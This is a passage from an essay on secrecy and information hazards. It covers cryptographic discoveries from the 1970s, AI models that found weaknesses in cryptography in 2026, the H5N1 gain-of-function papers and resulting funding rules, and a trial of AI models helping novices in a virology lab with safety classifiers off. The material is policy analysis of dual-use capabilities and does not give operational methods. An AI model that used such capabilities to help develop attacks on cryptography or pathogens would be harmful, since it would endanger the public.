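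The weights also carry much of the skill. Fuchs could pass on drawings, but not the judgement of the people who had made them, which is partly why the Soviet copy took four years. An attacker who downloads a model that is good at finding software flaws may need some skill to use it well, but doesn't have to learn how its developers trained it. Tacit knowledge therefore does much more to protect a developer's lead in building the next model than to protect the public from one that attackers can already download.

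Toner's point about falling costs also applies here. Physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb, but there is no known minimum number of chips for a given AI capability. If regulators kept lowering the limit on chips, they would soon have to count them in universities and hospitals, which have far more legitimate uses for chips than anyone has for weapons-grade uranium.

Controls on chips could still slow a government or company that wants to train the most advanced models, particularly if few countries can make the chips. They could also limit how many copies of a model an attacker runs. They offer much less protection against a capability that a model already has once its developer has published the weights or a thief has stolen them.

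## Cryptography: secret discoveries since the 1970s, and the weaknesses AI found in 2026

Anyone with a good idea in cryptography, the science of codes, can try it on an ordinary computer. A government that wants to keep the idea secret can therefore control little besides the idea itself, whereas with nuclear weapons it can also restrict fissile material. Historians can measure how long some cryptographic secrets lasted, because more than once a secret agency and an outside researcher made the same discovery, and both dates are now public.

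### Public-key cryptography, invented twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, a string of digits used both to scramble the text and to unscramble it. Armies and embassies spent a great deal on delivering keys safely. James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, found an alternative in an old American report on disguising telephone calls. In that scheme the person receiving the call adds noise to the line and then subtracts it, which only he can do because only he knows what he added. The caller needs no secret. In January 1970 Ellis argued in an internal paper that digital messages could, in principle, also be sent securely without a shared secret.

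In a public-key system, the recipient makes two linked keys. They publish one, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and keep the other secret to decrypt it. The system is safe only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one, so it needs a mathematical operation that is easy to do and very hard to undo. Nobody has proved that such operations exist, but AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* points out that messaging apps and secure websites depend on the assumption that they do.

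Ellis could not find a suitable operation, and GCHQ's mathematicians searched for more than three years. Clifford Cocks, a new recruit who knew some number theory, found one in November 1973. He used the fact that two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product.

A toy version of the scheme in use today shows how this works. The recipient picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, which in this example is also 3. To send the message "4", the sender raises 4 to the third power to get 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. He uses the seventh power because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20, which is (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). He can calculate that 20 only because he knows the primes. Anyone can split 33 into 3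 and 11, but real systems use primes about 300 digits long.

In January 1974 Malcolm Williamson, a colleague of Cocks, described a related method that two people with no shared secret could use over an open line. He wrote up a simpler version in August 1976. GCHQ told its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), about the discoveries but made little use of them at first, partly because computers were too slow.

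Outside the agencies, Ralph Merkle proposed a way of agreeing a key in public as a student project at Berkeley in the autumn of 1974. His teacher was unimpressed, and a journal rejected his first paper. At Stanford, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman were working on the same problem, although colleagues had warned Hellman that the NSA would already know anything he discovered. Diffie and Hellman published the general idea of public-key cryptography in November 1976, with a practical method of agreeing keys but no complete encryption scheme. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised a complete scheme in April 1977. Known by their initials as RSA, it was essentially the same as Cocks's.

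The warning to Hellman was correct, but the public researchers moved faster than GCHQ had. GCHQ took three years and ten months to get from Ellis's idea to Cocks's scheme, while public researchers took the same step within five months of Diffie and Hellman's paper. Diffie and Hellman also saw that a public-key system could produce digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message, an idea absent from GCHQ's papers. Today's secure websites and software updates depend on such signatures. GCHQ revealed its work in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

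### An attack that IBM and the NSA kept quiet

The other rediscovery was a way of breaking codes. In the early 1970s the American government wanted a standard cipher for banks and businesses. IBM submitted a design, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. IBM's designers had discovered a powerful attack by 1974 and built DES to resist it. The NSA, which already knew the attack, persuaded them to keep it secret.

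The technique, now called differential cryptanalysis, compares pairs of messages. Suppose a cipher begins by adding a secret key K to the message. An attacker chooses two messages, A and B, and has the cipher encrypt them. He doesn't know what either becomes after this first step, but he knows the difference between the results, because the key cancels out: (A + K) − (B + K) = A − B. Later steps scramble that difference, but in a badly designed cipher they do so unevenly, so some differences come out more often than they would by chance. The attacker can work out parts of the key by counting these differences over many pairs.

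Eli Biham and Adi Shamir presented the technique publicly in 1990. They noticed that DES withstood it surprisingly well, and that small changes to its internal tables made it much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had worked on DES at IBM, confirmed that it had been deliberately designed to resist the attack. He explained that publishing the reasons for the design would have revealed the attack, which would have worked against many other ciphers, and reduced the United States' advantage over other countries.

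| Discovery | In secret | In public | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
| The scheme now called RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Agreeing a key over an open line | Williamson, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 years 10 months |
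| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

The first interval falls to under five years if measured from Merkle's project instead. The last is a minimum, because the NSA has never said when it found the attack. These four cases are also not a fair sample of cryptographic secrets. They are known only because someone outside found the same thing and the agencies or their former partners later acknowledged the secret work, so the table omits any secret that nobody has rediscovered.

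Secrecy also had different effects in the two cases. By keeping public-key cryptography to themselves, the agencies withheld a defence. Differential cryptanalysis is a method of attack, so keeping it secret protected users of other weak ciphers from anyone who hadn't found it independently. But the designers of those ciphers couldn't guard against an attack they didn't know about. FEAL, a cipher which the Japanese telephone company NTT published in 1987, proved very weak against differential cryptanalysis.

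Users of DES were well protected against the attack but couldn't know it. They knew that the NSA had been involved and that the reasons for choosing the tables were secret, and many suspected a hidden back door. They also worried, with more reason, about the short key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours by trying one key after another.

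### From the Meyer letter to the relaxation of 2000

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen, warned the engineers' association that published Diffie and Hellman's paper that its members might be breaking the law. American arms export rules covered cryptography, and Meyer argued that they also covered technical papers that foreigners could read. The NSA denied having prompted him. MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper to *Scientific American* readers who had requested it. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two of his students' work himself because Stanford's lawyers thought a professor would be easier to defend than a student. Nobody was prosecuted, and MIT resumed mailing the paper. In 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that using the rules to stop researchers publishing was probably unconstitutional.

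The NSA then tried persuasion. Its director, Bobby Inman, had warned publicly that open research could damage national security, and in 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. George Davida, a computer scientist whom the government had briefly ordered to keep his own invention secret in 1978, dissented. Some researchers cooperated, but none had to, and the field was growing quickly in other countries. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper in which Merkle described new ciphers. The programmer John Gilmore got a copy from a reviewer and posted it on the internet.

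Export controls on products lasted longer. In the 1990s an American company could usually sell encryption abroad only if its keys were about 40 bits long, which gives roughly a trillion possible keys. A French student, Damien Doligez, broke one such key from Netscape's web browser in eight days in 1995, using idle computers at his institute and two universities. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so the 128-bit version that Netscape sold to Americans would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long to break.

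Officials struggled to apply the export rules to information. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which had source code printed in the back, but refused permission to export a disk with the same code. The distinction had some basis, because someone using the book would have to type the code in and correct the errors, but that only takes a few days.

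Phil Zimmermann had tested the rules in 1991 by releasing Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with strong keys. Copies reached other countries almost immediately. Customs officials investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. During the investigation, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book. Volunteers abroad later scanned a printed copy of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

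Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a cipher he had written, and the State Department told him he would need an arms dealer's licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and a panel of appeal judges upheld her decision in May 1999. The court then withdrew that opinion so a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the export rules before they did. From January 2000 companies could export ordinary encryption products with keys of any length after a single technical review, and anyone could publish source code online if they notified the government. Bernstein's case ended without a final ruling on whether source code is protected speech.

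### What the delay cost and gained

The agencies gained very little time by trying to stop researchers from publishing. MIT hesitated over the RSA paper for only a few months, and PGP spread within days. The limits on exported products had more effect. By the mid-1990s any competent programmer in Europe could read how to build strong encryption, but most people used whatever came with their browser, so the controls probably kept weak encryption in widespread use for several years longer. Patents on RSA and on Diffie and Hellman's method also slowed the adoption of strong encryption in the United States.

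Most of what the agencies learned from that extra time is secret. In 2020, the *Washington Post* and German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to more than a hundred countries. The case suggests how useful weak encryption was to the agencies, but because they gained this access by corrupting a supplier, it doesn't show how much weak encryption the export rules produced.

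The harms are easier to find. Foreign customers had reason to avoid American products, and programmers who wanted one version for everybody sometimes chose the weak one. Internet software also kept supporting weak keys long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers showed that two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, could make browsers and servers use those keys. FREAK initially affected roughly a third of secure websites.

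In 1996 a National Research Council committee, most of whose members had received classified briefings, judged that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. That seems right in hindsight, since online banking and shopping would hardly have been possible without it. But the committee was considering tools for protecting information. Much of the history of cryptographic secrecy is also about such tools, so it is a weaker guide to discoveries that can only break them.

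### Two results that AI researchers published

By 2026 AI models could contribute to that kind of discovery. The world was already replacing much of its public-key cryptography because a sufficiently large quantum computer could break it, though nobody is known to have built one large enough. NIST, the American standards institute, had approved three replacements, known as post-quantum standards, in 2024 and was considering more.

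In July Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in one candidate, a digital signature method called HAWK. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes how the model, given two public keys set as challenges for HAWK's smallest version, took a few hours on one server to recover keys good enough to forge signatures. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that the attack cut the effort needed to break that version by a factor of about 67 million, or roughly 2²⁶. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the disclosure because repairing it would have made it too large or too slow to compete.

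Another team, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6, had independently attacked HAWK by a different mathematical route. The overlap isn't surprising, because NIST had publicly invited people to attack HAWK. But researchers with similar AI models made these related discoveries in the same season, whereas the secret and public inventors of the 1970s were years apart.

Publishing the HAWK attack did little harm because nobody depended on HAWK yet. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes in public. Organisations were choosing new cryptography anyway, and methods that survived such testing would deserve more confidence.

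Anthropic's next disclosure went less smoothly, because rumours got out before the papers did. In November it had privately shown several cryptographers theoretical results about lattices, the mathematical structures on which two of the new standards rely. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz traces the rumours partly to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote on 25 November that AI companies were almost certainly holding back major discoveries. Four days later Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had received a briefing, posted a scrambled fingerprint of the main paper's title. Such a fingerprint lets someone prove later that they knew a text without revealing it at the time, but a short, guessable text needs random characters mixed in to keep it secret. Hoskinson hadn't added any, and somebody had recovered the title by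 the next morning.

Anthropic published four papers on the evening of 30 November. The most prominent described a quantum algorithm that would beat earlier methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. At the key sizes in use, it was much slower than the best existing attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, made up of more than twenty cryptographers, advised everyone to continue moving to the new standards. Another finding in the papers increased confidence in a related family of designs.

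The mathematician Elliot Glazer complained that weeks of secrecy about a harmless result had caused needless panic. Mallory Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, was more sympathetic to the researchers. Knodel wished that commentators had waited for the disclosure, and pointed out that cryptographers routinely plan for their methods to fail. Glazer had a point about these papers, but outsiders could not have ruled out a serious finding behind the rumours, and two days later it emerged that there was one.

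### The findings of December 2026

On 2 December the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. It called these discoveries, together with the possibility of quantum computers, a "significant threat". In Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*, the Associated Press also reported a second, more reassuring statement from the NSA and two other parts of the American government, which said they did not think recent advances in AI posed an immediate and widespread threat. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's call to adopt the post-quantum standards.

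The two official statements can both be right, because a threat may be serious without being immediate. But Anthropic and outside cryptographers had just said that the lattice papers had little practical effect. The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’* reports that some cryptographers therefore took the NSA's warning as a sign of another, undisclosed discovery. Georgy Flerov had drawn a similar conclusion in 1942 from American physicists' silence. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, publicly confirmed that he had been briefed on something important and couldn't yet give the details.

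The two companies confirmed the inference three days later, in the joint statement that OpenAI published on 5 December. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models "in recent months". The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and they are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards do not have these weaknesses and that the public faces no immediate danger. They had told the American government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

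They did not say which cryptography is affected, how an attack would work or when the discoveries were made. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The statement also leaves unclear whether the companies found the same weaknesses, since "separately" could mean that two teams reached the same result or that they reached different results in the same broad area. The companies did not explain how much of the work their models did. If a model did most of it with little guidance, anyone who obtains a comparable model may be able to repeat it, but far fewer people could if experienced cryptographers had to direct the model closely.

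The companies' account has some outside support. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the *Financial Times*, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. He too saw no immediate danger. But outside researchers have not had the chance to check the findings publicly that they had with HAWK and the lattice papers.

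### The reported request to stop

The companies have not confirmed newspaper reports that the NSA asked them to stop. According to *The New York Times*, as relayed in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the agency asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The NSA did not immediately reply when the news agency AFP asked about this. HeadTopics gives a narrower account, in which the NSA asked for a pause before the rumours began and wanted any such research to go through tightly defined teams working closely with the agency.

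The narrower request would let research continue under supervision, while the broader one would end it, at least for a time. It's also unclear what the companies agreed to. They wrote in the present tense that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, which AFP took as an apparent sign that the tests were continuing. Continued testing wouldn't show that they refused the request, since a few supervised teams could run the tests.

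The companies defended the work by citing Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's top prize. They paraphrased her as arguing that week that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, though some news reports attributed the argument to the companies themselves. The companies added that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act, and that people come to trust cryptography when it survives repeated attempts to break it.

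Goldwasser makes a version of the diffusion argument, and the history partly supports it. The NSA could not have stopped Diffie, Hellman or Biham by asking IBM to stop its own research. In 2026 two American companies made discoveries within the same period, so a foreign laboratory with similar models might well do the same. If the companies had stopped looking, defenders would have had no warning.

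But the argument leaves out how long an adversary would take to find the answer alone, and whether it could steal the answer sooner. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that the two companies' security was at or slightly below the third of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. At that level a company can resist ordinary criminals but not a foreign state's spies. If the report is accurate, a rival government could steal each new attack a company discovers, perhaps years before it would have found the attack itself.

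So the case for continuing the research depends partly on security, and a small, closely guarded team might be better than either stopping or carrying on as before. But the NSA attacks other countries' codes as well as defending American ones, so a team it supervised might find it harder to insist on fixing a weakness that the agency would prefer to exploit. In this case, however, the NSA publicly called for the affected cryptography to be replaced.

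### A warning that both sides can read

The announcement is an idea hazard because it confirms that there are weaknesses to find, even though it contains no method. Before December, a foreign intelligence agency that searched the internet's cryptography with AI models risked wasting a lot of money on mathematics that had resisted attack for decades. It now knows that two companies succeeded with models close to the current frontier. The announcement is also an attention hazard, because the companies said the post-quantum standards were unaffected, so the agency can leave those out of its search.

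People started guessing at explanations on the day of the NSA's warning. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes an investor who publicly listed some that day. The hint is most useful to governments with skilled codebreakers, powerful models and plenty of computing power, though they probably suspected something already.

The companies could hardly have protected people while keeping completely quiet. Banks, hospitals, software firms and government departments all over the world have to act to replace cryptography, and they would have wondered why the work was suddenly urgent. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the agency asked the operators of the most sensitive American systems to find out where they use vulnerable cryptography, change what they buy,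 and plan to replace hardware that cannot be updated. Organizations could not do any of this on a large scale without attackers noticing.

Defenders also didn't need the details, because replacement standards were ready. A programmer usually has to know where a software flaw is before he can repair it, but a bank that moves to the post-quantum standards can protect its future messages without learning what was wrong with the old mathematics. Withholding the method therefore harms defenders much less than it would have in, say, 2014, when NIST had not yet begun its competition for new standards. It also harms them less than the secrecy about differential cryptanalysis did, because the designers of other ciphers needed to know that attack to resist it.

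Secrecy still has drawbacks here. Defenders who don't know which systems are most exposed can't easily decide what to replace first. Independent researchers can't check that the new standards are free of the weakness, so they have to trust the companies and the NSA, whose record on this is mixed. The NSA secretly strengthened DES, but it also promoted a random number generator that researchers later found could contain a back door. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014, after leaked documents made the suspicion much stronger. The cryptographers who reviewed the lattice papers asked AI companies to share which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. Publishing this information would help with the problem of trust, but it would also make the vulnerable systems easier to find.

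The value of the head start depends on how quickly organisations move. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, with critical systems done sooner. Most others have longer. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that new American national security purchases must use quantum-resistant methods from January 2027, and that an executive order had moved the federal deadline for completing the change from 2035 to 2030. CNA's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat but risk not immediate* gives Britain's targets as 2031 for the most important services and 2035 for the rest. Both governments set these dates with quantum computers in mind, before the findings were public.

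Attackers may not take that long. AISI measured a short lag in hacking ability between closed and open-weight models. If the same lag applied to mathematical codebreaking, openly available models might be able to do similar work in 2027 or 2028, when many governments and companies would still be using the old cryptography. Nobody has shown that it does apply, and the models behind these findings were still unreleased.

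Replacing a cipher protects only what people encrypt afterwards, not the encrypted data that adversaries already hold. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt when they can. The cryptographer Michele Mosca devised a simple test for this risk, originally for quantum computers. Let *x* be the number of years for which information must stay secret, *y* the years until its owner stops using the old cryptography, and *z* the years until an attacker can break that cryptography. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, an attacker will be able to read some of the information while it still needs to be secret.

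If a hospital finishes its move at the end of 2030, four years after the announcement, and its records must stay private for ten years, then *x* + *y* is 14, and attackers must remain unable to break the old methods until the end of 2040. If the hospital finished by the middle of 2027, the total would fall to about ten and a half years. Even then, the secret would have to last longer than GCHQ's lead in public-key cryptography, and at least two companies have now found weaknesses.

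Delay helps protect data that adversaries have already collected, even if defenders don't use the extra time, because most secrets lose their value with age. A stolen password may be useless within months and a company's merger plans within a year or two, but medical records and the names of intelligence sources can stay sensitive for a lifetime. If the companies keep the method secret for five years, they will protect much of what attackers have already recorded, although people with longer-lasting secrets will still be exposed.

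## Pathogen research: withholding from journals, then from AI models

When biologists learn how a virus might become more dangerous, defenders need vaccines, drugs or better surveillance, which can take years to develop. They can't replace the human immune system the way a bank can replace a broken cipher. A delay is therefore worth more in biology than in most fields, provided that defenders can use the findings in the meantime. In December 2011 American officials tried to restrict two papers on bird flu in this way, but the plan collapsed within four months.

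### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. By January 2012 laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, 340 of them fatal, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. But some virologists thought mild cases were going uncounted. The virus rarely spread from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

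The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises it on legitimate research that could be misused, to review both papers. The board had no legal power over journals. All 23 members recommended publishing the papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Scientists with a legitimate need would still get those details. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the members mainly feared deliberate misuse, but also accidents in laboratories that copied the work.

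This plan could at best contain a data hazard. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, Fouchier had already told a conference that he had made "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Anyone following the news knew that such a virus was possible and which laboratories had made it.

Sharing the details with selected scientists proved harder than removing them from the papers. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that *Science* agreed to the cuts on condition that the government write a plan for giving the details to every responsible scientist who asked. Someone would have had to decide which scientists qualified, across many countries, and stop them from passing the details on. Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism for this and that no agency was willing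 to do the job.

Export controls also made it harder to publish the papers only in part. CTV News reported that the controls took effect once anyone withheld information for security reasons, so cutting the papers would have made it illegal to share the removed parts as planned. Similar rules had once discouraged cryptographers from publishing at all.

At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The NSABB met again in late March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

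The board's reasons were mixed. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, said members had considered clearer manuscripts, unpublished data on the disease, and security information, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012). Kawaoka told Scientific American, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that he had been able to show how few further changes the viruses already circulating might need, which would make the findings useful for surveillance. The board, however, thought the data might not be "immediately helpful" to public health, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. One member complained that officials had arranged the process to favor one outcome, and CTV News reported a member's remark that the board would have preferred to stick with redaction.

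The reversal is poor evidence that the details were harmless. Members had become less worried about the research, but they also had to choose between publishing everything and withholding the details from almost everyone. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Meanwhile 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, had agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year, and governments used some of that time to write rules.

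### Rules for experiments instead of papers

Holtcamp observed that once a manuscript exists, its spread is almost impossible to control. A funding agency can refuse a grant before there is anything to leak, so after 2012 the American government concentrated on which experiments to fund.

Its 2013 rules set seven conditions for funding work that made H5N1 more transmissible. One was that natural evolution could produce the same virus, which Epstein calls the "No Blue Sky" principle. Studying a virus that would almost certainly never arise outside a laboratory protects hardly anyone, and the laboratory becomes the most likely source of an outbreak. Another was that researchers would share their results widely, so officials were supposed to settle the question of secrecy in advance by declining to fund work whose results they would later want to hide.

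| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| March 2012 | Began reviewing the research it funded on 15 pathogens and toxins |
| February 2013 | Set seven conditions for funding work that made H5N1 more transmissible |
| October 2014 | Paused funding for some influenza, SARS and MERS research after safety lapses at federal laboratories |
| 2017 | Replaced the pause with higher-level review of proposals |
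| May 2024 | Combined its separate review systems, with effect from May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Ordered a replacement and suspended funding for potentially dangerous work |
| July 2026 | Banned funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research |

Epstein criticises the 2024 version for dropping the No Blue Sky principle. That version never took full effect. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The officials missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay.

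The United States Government (2026) finally issued the replacement, its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 20 July 2026. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition of such work. Federal agencies may no longer fund research likely to make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven broad ways, such as helping it spread or recreating an extinct one, if the research could seriously harm society. An independent body will review borderline proposals. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a longstanding critic of such research, concluded that the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

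The ban has large gaps. It doesn't cover privately funded work, which Congress would have to pass a law to stop. Researchers may still use computers to design new forms of biological agents, unless a foreign country or institution "of concern" takes part. The White House will, however, set up a group to monitor how AI and biology are combined. Officials included information hazards among the harms that can make research too dangerous to fund, but they left publication to the journals, suggesting only that editors "could consider" stricter review. Editors may not be well prepared for this. In a survey that Holtcamp described in 2012, only 7.7% of the 155 life science journals that replied had a written policy on research that could be misused.

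Scientists disagree about how much useful work the ban will stop. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who favours stricter controls, thinks officials could apply it in ways that are "too permissive" or "too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. In the same article, the biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall calls the ban an attempt to chill all research on infectious disease. Of the 40 projects that agencies suspended in 2025 and still have on hold, about half concern tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause the next pandemic.

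A narrower rule need not affect many laboratories. Holtcamp cited a review of 3,444 NIH progress reports whose initial screening flagged 2.9% as potentially open to misuse. Another team flagged 1.6% of 734 research registrations as possibly more serious, but on closer inspection found none whose results anyone could readily use to harm the public.

### Whether publication was the bottleneck

Nobody is known to have used the H5N1 papers in an attack. That is only mildly reassuring, because few groups have wanted to start a pandemic, and a government with a secret programme would not announce it. Historians and social scientists have found better evidence in programmes that tried to make biological weapons.

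The Soviet Union had the largest biological weapons programme, with tens of thousands of staff and its own secret research literature. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). When Soviet officials set up a new anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, its staff received written instructions from scientists who had already done the work, but they still needed experienced people from older sites and several years of adjustment. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also blames the programme's secrecy for some of its problems, because managers kept teams apart and scientists couldn't learn from colleagues who had solved the same difficulty.

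In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel argued that civilian science depends on practice, as MacKenzie and Spinardi had found bomb design did. In 2002 American researchers announced that they had made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, and many commentators concluded that terrorists could soon do the same. Vogel found that the team had relied on techniques its laboratory had refined over many years, and that experienced scientists elsewhere had struggled with some of them even with written instructions.

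The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientifically trained members and years with little police interference. It tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s but apparently killed nobody with either. A nerve agent made by its chemists killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed several imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) and concluded that biological weapons had been harder for the group than chemical ones, partly because its members lacked hands-on skill. They found this only somewhat reassuring, because a group can keep trying if nobody stops it.

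Crude attacks need far less expertise. In 1984 followers of the guru Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in an Oregon town and made 751 people ill, though none died. They did not need advanced research, so withholding it would not have stopped them.

In the more ambitious programmes, then, people usually had enough information but lacked the skill to use it. That may change, because an AI model, unlike a journal article, can answer a beginner's questions at every step, examine a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong. If a model can supply part of the missing skill, publishing its weights spreads skill that publishing papers never did. Developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-assisted attack, including a biological one, as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*.

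### A trial with 153 novices

AI models already outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, of whether the models help beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

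The participants worked four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions or teacher, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

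The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference of one person.

Other results favoured the AI group a little. It had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

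After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would complete a task with the internet alone, the estimate implies that about 28% would with AI, though the data are consistent with anything from 15% to 52%. The trial makes a very large effect unlikely for those models and users, but does not show whether there was a moderate effect or none.

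The study was also too small. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. They calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The internet group's results also bear on publication, because these participants had access to a vast scientific literature and a stocked laboratory, and more than 90% of them still failed. But over half kept their cells alive without a teacher, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. So tacit knowledge may be a high barrier at some stages of the work and a fairly low one at others. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone do a task conveys what text leaves out.

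The trial can't show what later models would do. Participants had GPT-5 only for the last few weeks, and companies have since released several more capable generations. The 2025 models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences, a weakness that newer specialised tools reduce. People are also getting better at using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Trained biologists might gain more than novices because they can tell when a model is wrong. But an attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials, which the trial provided, and combine the separate steps into one project. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

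### Keeping knowledge out of a model

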